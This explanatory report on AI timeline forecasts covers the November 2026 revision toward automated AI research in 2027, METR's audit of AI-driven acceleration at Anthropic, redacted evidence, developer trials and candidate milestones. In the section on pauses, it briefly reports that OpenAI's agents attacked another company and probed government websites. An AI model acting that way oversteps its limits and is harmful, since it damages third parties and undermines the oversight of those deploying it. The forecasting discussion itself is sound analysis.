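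Ramez Naam's objection concerns R. He gave a sceptic's account of self-improvement in September (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026) and turned to Anthropic's faster progress in November. He notes that some of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Investment can raise R just as AI labour can, but investment does not rise automatically when software improves. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed, so their analysis weakens the case for strong feedback without ruling it out.

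### The November 2026 revision

One of the model's developers had written in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager to compare the model's predictions with real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation. An opportunity came in November, when METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from this an *AI-driven acceleration* of 1.7. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which makes the acceleration 1.72. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, for which the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

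Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Other forecasters also expected less. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

METR's report was the main reason all the authors moved their forecasts for a SAR to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Lifland by about 2030. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

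The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose a rival model had given the observed acceleration a 40% chance, compared with the August model's 4%. If the measurement is certainly right, it favours the rival by ten to one. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the measurement is unreliable, and that an unreliable measurement would come out this high 20% of the time under either model. The result then has a 30% chance under the rival and a 12% chance under the August model, so it favours the rival by only two and a half to one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's public report, so outsiders can't do much to narrow this uncertainty.

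The authors used several methods to produce new dates for a SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
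| Davidson's simple model, if software feedback alone can cause an explosion | during 2027 |
| August model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, because several use Anthropic's own figures and two depend on what employees say about their productivity. Most leave out further speed-up from automation, which could make their forecasts too late, but all assume that no new obstacle appears between today's systems and a SAR. Davidson's model gives 2027 only by assuming the kind of feedback that sceptics doubt.

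The February date comes from running the August model many times with different parameters and discarding the runs that did not match METR's estimate. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the growth between May and November was slower than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

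This filtering keeps the structure of a model that has just failed a test. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 reached 1.7, so the new forecast comes from unusual combinations of parameters. If the mistake is in the equations, those runs may match November for the wrong reasons and be misleading about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the parameters and the structure, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is how the model handles coding near the Automated Coder milestone. Until they find the cause, the February date deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, which don't depend on the failed model's entire structure.

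### Objections to the revision

The most detailed criticism is in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind, argues that computing power for experiments probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR found that computing power for training was not a large part of the explanation, but did not rule out computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model built by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. If the effects multiply, that leaves a factor of 1.9 / 1.24 = 1.53 for everything else, including AI.

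Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers productive enough to explain an acceleration of 1.7. Labour is only one input to research, so the labour uplift has to be much larger than the overall acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, making every researcher seven times faster produces an acceleration of only about 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that a company with such an uplift would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI, which he finds hard to believe. His figure fits research output rising with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), in which case making everyone seven times faster has the same effect as having 49 times as many people.

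OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the square-root rule, this implies an uplift of √(1 / 0.6), or about 1.3, from which Tadepalli calculates an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. But the researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

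Tadepalli argues that if AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away. But Google DeepMind, which seemed far behind in mid-2026, has since caught up in public models, even though its reported progress in automating research looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Money, staff or new ideas could still close such a gap for a time, so DeepMind's catching up is only modest further evidence against strong feedback.

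Forecasters also disagree about how long it would take to get from a SAR to AI that can do all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project treats this step as further AI research, which automated researchers would complete quickly. People who forecast later dates often think it depends on collecting data about law, management and other fields, which takes time however fast the research goes. METR's report covers only AI research at one company, so it gives people who expect a long delay after a SAR little evidence about how long that delay will be.

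Even people who accept most of the new evidence disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people who suddenly switched to earlier dates should have done so months before. For forecasts of 2045, a difference of a year or two matters much less than whether the feedback extends to work outside AI research.

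### Chips, power, money and pauses

Every model needs a separate forecast of computing power, because it can't derive one from the progress of software. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) said in July that the world's available computing power was tripling each year, although the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20%. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from other sources, such as better chips and a larger share of production going to AI. That share can't exceed 100%, so growth will slow unless chips improve faster or manufacturers build more machines. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, which suggests that demand was already growing faster than supply.

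Electricity is another limit, since chips can't run until a data centre has enough power, and new power stations and grid connections often take years. AI might eventually help design better chips and build power stations faster, but the AI Futures Model omits both effects.

Investment depends on whether customers keep paying. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending about $600bn on equipment and buildings in 2026 and will need roughly that much revenue every year to earn a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of over $200bn by the end of the year. Revenue was growing fast enough to close the gap, but no such trend can continue for long. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing exponentially at its recent rate, it would exceed the present output of the world economy in early 2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo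 (2026) said they expected training computation and the human research workforce to grow more slowly, which would slow progress, leaving aside any help from AI. Halstead noted in August that the model's data on such inputs dated from the previous December, and that he now expected more investment.

People can also decide to stop developing AI. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause after OpenAI's agents probed government websites. These pauses were short compared with the years in most forecasts. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the debate had moved on to laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then published a second essay on pacing AI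 development, with five elements he wanted in legislation, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

Until August, the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues were ambiguous about decisions to slow development. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, but some had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Estimating the chance of a SAR in the actual world also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would achieve.

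For example, suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 60% without a substantial slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. The same forecaster could truthfully call a SAR by that date likely without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall. Sarma and colleagues recommend publishing forecasts for several policies, because a government learns little from a single probability about whether its decisions would change the outcome.

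The chance of a slowdown also depends on the pace of progress. OpenAI paused because its agents had become capable enough to cause serious incidents, so governments and companies are more likely to intervene if AI advances quickly. A slowdown would therefore mostly remove the earliest dates from an unconditional forecast. If it lasted a year or two, machine intelligence could still arrive long before 2045, and the computing power built in the meantime would let developers recover some of the lost time. A lasting international halt could move the date beyond 2045 even if the AI Futures Project is right about all the technical questions.

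## How much AI speeds up AI research: experiments and audits

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for automated research to 2027 mainly because METR had estimated how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Nobody can observe this speedup directly. Experimenters can make a fair comparison by randomly assigning when people use AI, but they need tasks small enough to repeat hundreds of times. Auditors can examine a company's whole research process, but they can only compare the company with its own past because there is no identical company working without AI.

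### Trials with software developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) published the later trial's results and compared them with those of the original trial, which it had already reported:

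| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that developers in the original trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about that much. He attributes part of the effect to inexperience with AI. Even so, the mistake is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity gains.

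Both intervals from the later trial include zero, so those results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference. Partly from talking to the developers, METR still thinks AI was probably helping them more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It also thinks the trial missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant people less reason to agree. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

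Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, cutting the total from 100 hours to 69.5, or about 30%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will find a saving of only 5%. Randomising the remaining seven can't correct the error, because they don't represent all of the developer's work.

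Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

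METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for all of their tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part, and 57 developers provide far fewer comparisons than 800 tasks. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay.

The later trial's result is probably a lower limit on how much the AI tools of late 2025 helped these developers. It is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic a year later, because researchers there have better models and much of the work isn't programming.

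### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, staff numbers, merged code and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

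The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement is less precise than the statistical interval because the index could be a misleading measure of progress. The team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

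The estimate depends heavily on models that the public can't use. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

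The figure also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below the company's normal pace, recent progress would be only about 1.5 times normal. Points on a capability index also don't represent equal amounts of ability, so a faster rise in points could partly reflect how the index spaces its scores.

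METR also lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. There is no obvious way to tell whether these errors are larger than those in the other direction.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If training computation grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it could still account for much of the progress in both periods without explaining why progress sped up.

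METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stresses that this number is very uncertain. It concludes more cautiously that AI probably accounts for more than half. If the share were exactly half, an acceleration of 1.9 would include an AI-driven acceleration of 1.45, compared with the 1.72 calculated earlier for an 80% share.

Both calculations mix two periods, because the 80% describes October 2026 and the 1.9 is the average since October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of the advances behind Mythos Preview, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, supports this. In interviews with the company, the people involved said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least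 substantiate in public.

If METR is right about October, AI's contribution must therefore have grown during the year. Staff told METR that by October AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could prevent further progress during the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. However, its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR is not confident in its current assessment. Failing to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks is also weaker evidence than measuring how much spare capacity remains. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than forecasting it.

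### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely.

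Readers can therefore see the benchmark trend but can't reconstruct the 80%. They also can't test whether the missing evidence has another explanation, and METR says much of it has several plausible ones. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also criticised Anthropic's evidence before, finding in May that a survey of model use in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the survey was poorly worded (METR, 2026).

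Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, is an example of what outside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. These statements are consistent, but someone who read only the public version could easily imagine a much smaller effect.

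METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the reviewers, goes further, concluding from reading the review and Anthropic's safety policy that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

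Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other companies go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". That analysis could settle the most important questions only if it included the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, and McCandlish's reasons for secrecy apply there too.

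### From merged code to research output

Outsiders can still use figures that Anthropic publishes about itself. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also think, read, design experiments and discuss results. Kwa tried to estimate the effect on research, but he presents his answer as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

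He starts with a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half and that AI doesn't help with other work. If code output rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This factor is the labour uplift, which is how many times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it.

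The formula assumes a particular answer to the question of how easily extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the formula and lower when each kind of work is of little use without the other. Kwa tried a range of values:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
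| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because each assumption has to fit the same eightfold rise in code. If extra code is hard to use without more of the other work, researchers will have spent less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive. If code can easily replace other work, they will have shifted time into coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same rise. The estimates match unusually closely for an eightfold rise and would differ more for a much larger or smaller one.

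The uplift is much more sensitive to β. In the simple formula, the uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it is roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they started using AI.

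The estimate also assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, but AI often writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's original trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code. In a version of the model where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, that implies an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

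Researchers might also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate web page for watching an experiment run, which adds thousands of lines of code but little research. But any help from AI with reading or planning would raise the uplift. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. That is plausible for the second quarter of 2026, but it depends on β and on the quality of code that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect.

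### From research output to overall progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and gains for individuals don't add up to the same gain for the company.

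Self-reported gains from AI also depend on whether people are reporting speed or value. In May, METR (2026) designed a survey with separate questions about the two. An engineer who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours works 12 times as fast on it. But if the chart would not have been worth two hours of her time, the time saved overstates the value AI added.

Even if an estimate of how much AI speeds up research labour is correct, overall progress speeds up by less, because labour is only one input to research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering produced a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up overall. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

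The table roughly converts labour uplift into overall progress to show how much these steps matter. It uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, in which the pace of research rises in proportion to labour uplift raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. It then assumes that research supplies 70% of overall progress and that the other 30% continues at its old pace.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Pace of research | Overall acceleration |
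|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | average of self-reports in METR's survey work | 1.46 times | 1.3 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's simple formula | 1.77 times | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | uplift needed to double the pace of research | 2 times | 1.7 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9 times | 3.0 |

By this conversion, Anthropic's AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 would require a labour uplift of 3.5. Kwa's figure is lower, but the two estimates are compatible because Kwa's describes the spring, when the company's code output was still growing quickly. The staff polls imply an acceleration of 3, at the top of METR's range, which suggests that 12 overstates the true uplift.

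The conversion from labour uplift to acceleration is uncertain, though. Tadepalli used a different model, by Greenblatt, in which a sevenfold uplift produces only about a 1.6-fold acceleration. If that model is right, either AI has made Anthropic's researchers far more productive than the code figures suggest, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Even an accurate measurement of labour uplift would not settle how much AI speeds up research without better evidence about how much labour and computing power each contribute.

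### How much research AI does by itself

Companies also measure how much of the research AI carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. Outsiders can't easily check whether those ratings are fair.

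The share of work that AI leads is different from a speed-up. If the 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. At 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold, so the same rise in the index would add far more speed when the index is already high. The index also leaves out AI's help with tasks that people still lead, which according to METR is the main way AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

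OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 report by Help Net Security, says that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is therefore evidence that agents can do substantial parts of a research project, but it doesn't establish that they can run one alone.

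Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

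The original authors knew the questions well, though they may have preferred their own approach. The larger limitation is that there were only two cases. If agents produced acceptable research 78% of the time, they would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The two failures therefore rule out near-perfect performance but provide little evidence about whether agents usually fail. Newer models may also do better than those Kirgis and colleagues tested.

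Their result does agree with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. A company could therefore speed up its research considerably while people still decided what to investigate. Each further improvement in coding would help less, because choosing experiments would take up a growing share of the remaining time.

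### Why faster research doesn't give a date for HLMI

How much sooner high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives if research speed doubles depends on how much work remains and how much of it speeds up. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was 2042, sixteen years after 2026. If all the necessary progress went twice as fast from now on, HLMI would arrive in eight years, in 2034. If only half of it sped up, and the two halves had to happen one after the other, HLMI would arrive in twelve years, in 2038.

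Both dates could be too early. Some of the researchers surveyed may already have expected AI to speed up research, and subtracting that effect again would count it twice.

None of the studies shows how much of the remaining work has sped up. Anthropic's index focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined work. METR's trials covered open-source programming, while Kirgis and colleagues tested computer-based research. HLMI also includes physical jobs. Faster AI research could produce better software for controlling robots, but engineers would still have to build the robots, test them on real jobs and make them cheaper. Even an accurate measurement of research speed at Anthropic wouldn't show how long that would take.

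## Which milestones would narrow the forecasts

A milestone narrows a forecast only if people who expect machine intelligence soon and people who expect it later disagree about how likely the milestone is. An event that both groups expect gives neither a reason to change its forecast, even if the event is widely reported.

### How to tell whether a milestone is informative

Suppose a forecaster thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is as likely to arrive by 2045 (the early view) as it is to arrive later or never (the late view). She picks an event with a deadline and gives it an 80% chance of happening in time if the early view is right, and a 10% chance if the late view is right.

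The event then has a 45% chance overall, of which 40 percentage points come from the early view. If it happens, the probability of the early view rises to 40/45, or 89%. If the deadline passes without it, the probability falls to 10/55, or 18%.

One measure of her uncertainty is the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives the early view. It is 0.25 at even odds and zero when she is certain. After the deadline it will be 0.10 or 0.15, depending on the result, and the average weighted by the likelihood of each result is 0.126. She can therefore expect the event to halve her variance.

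If a forecaster starts with even odds between the two views, the expected share of variance removed by learning whether an event happened is (a − b)² / (4m(1 − m)), where a and b are the event's probabilities under the two views and m is their average. The table gives this share for three events.

| Chance if early | Chance if late | Early view if it happens | Early view if it doesn't | Expected cut in variance |
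|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% | 49% |
| 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 2% |

Suppose a milestone has a 95% chance of happening if machine intelligence arrives by 2045 and a 70% chance if it doesn't. The milestone will probably happen, but it would barely change a forecaster's estimate. One with chances of 5% and 0.1% would nearly settle the question, but it probably won't happen.

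The deadline matters too, because a check in 2028 is better evidence about 2030 than about 2045. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to HLMI before 2035, 25% to HLMI between 2035 and 2045, and 50% to the late view. The chance that an event happens by 2028 might be 80%, 20% and 10% in those three cases. If it happens, her probability of HLMI by 2045 rises to 83%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 36%, since machines could miss a 2028 deadline and still reach HLMI in the early 2040s.

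She also can't treat every success as independent evidence, because better models would cause many of the milestones below. If two events each had an 80% chance under the early view and a 10% chance under the other, and were independent within each view, seeing both would raise the probability of the early view to 98%. If the two always occurred together, seeing both would raise it only to 89%.

Finally, people need to agree beforehand on how to judge whether a milestone has been reached. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with specialised software that rival developers can't use, and 62.7% with the neutral standard software. A forecast of "above 90%" that didn't name the software could have been judged either right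 or wrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. The puzzles' organisers replied that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

### Conditional forecasts and what divides forecasters

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. The 89% and 18% above are conditional forecasts, and their weighted average must equal her original forecast (0.45 × 89% + 0.55 × 18% = 50%). A forecaster who says that success would bring her dates forward a lot but failure would leave them unchanged is contradicting herself, unless she thinks success is very unlikely.

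To find such questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecasts if it did or didn't happen. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

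Those forecasts concerned the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so the ranking of questions doesn't carry over to forecasts of when machine intelligence will arrive. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. A question on Kurzweil's long-standing bet about the Turing test had 0.27%, so these forecasters expected to learn very little from a prediction that people have debated for decades. The sample was small, and nobody yet knows whether the eight forecasters will revise their views as they said they would.

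The experts, who were highly concerned about AI, learned most from questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI safe. The more sceptical superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harm. A single list of milestones is therefore unlikely to persuade everyone equally.

On arrival dates, Wiblin names four disagreements that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

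- how many of a researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people;
- whether current models lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples;
- how far training on checkable work, such as coding, improves performance on everything else;
- whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back even after AI had replaced the staff.

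The candidate milestones below bear on these disagreements. Thresholds marked "proposed here" come from no source.

### Research from question to accepted result

A fair trial would give an AI system 40 open research questions and leave it to choose the methods, run the experiments and write the papers without human help. Reviewers at a leading venue would judge the papers without knowing who wrote them, and other teams would repeat the main experiments. Under the threshold proposed here, the system passes if reviewers accept at least eight papers and the repeated experiments confirm their results. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions. If each of the system's papers had that chance of acceptance, reviewers would accept at least eight about 82% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, they would do so about 4% of the time.

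In the closest published trial, by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Choosing what to investigate seems to be the weak point. Wiblin describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where the company's researchers later thought they had gone in the wrong one, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged the suggestions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on a harder set of tasks across eleven fields, including AI self-improvement and chip design.

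People who forecast early dates expect AI to pass this test soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Wiblin thinks full automation of AI research is plausible that year. Those who forecast later dates expect AI to run more and more experiments while humans continue to choose the questions.

Sarma and colleagues similarly propose that planners revise the assumptions behind their long-timeline scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August makes that threshold look close, but work that Claude "leads" under supervision may not count as substantially automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest several measures that would be harder to misread in combination, including how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs,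 and how much of its research budget goes to capital rather than labour. If AI were replacing researchers, a company should be able to show it with payroll data as well as its own ratings of its models.

A pass could mislead if the questions happened to suit machines. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts show how much AI can produce when a computer can check each step, but we can't infer from them how much it would produce in research where an experiment takes months. A failure could also mislead, for example if a venue refused papers without a human author.

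### Weeks of work at 95% reliability

RAND's other trigger is AI that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. The leading models already complete about half of the tasks that take a person roughly a working week, so a milestone would need a higher success rate to be informative. The proposed test is a 95% success rate on unseen tasks that each take a skilled person two weeks, in at least three fields.

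The smallest test that could show, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time is 59 tasks with no failures. At 80 hours each, a person would need more than two working years to do them all once. The scoring must also be nearly perfect. If graders wrongly fail 3% of good work, even a flawless model would pass all 59 tasks only one time in six. A larger set that allows a few failures would be fairer.

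METR's formula helps show what each side should predict. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon is about 30 times shorter. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on 80-hour tasks would then have a 50% horizon of about 2,400 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every four months, models would reach that level in autumn 2028. In OpenAI's records of its own research, by the rough fit given earlier, the 80% horizon was 16 minutes in October and was doubling every 19 months. At that pace it would reach 80 hours around 2039, and 95% reliability would come later still. Checking at the end of 2029 whether models have 95% reliability on 80-hour tasks would therefore separate the two trends well.

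Recent results depend heavily on how neatly the work is laid out. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, and the best model passes 45.9% of them. The projects in the AA-Briefcase benchmark also represent weeks of work, but models have to find what they need in thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. No model scored 50% or more on 31 of the 91 tasks. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard that many human consultants might also fail, so the test needs a human score for comparison.

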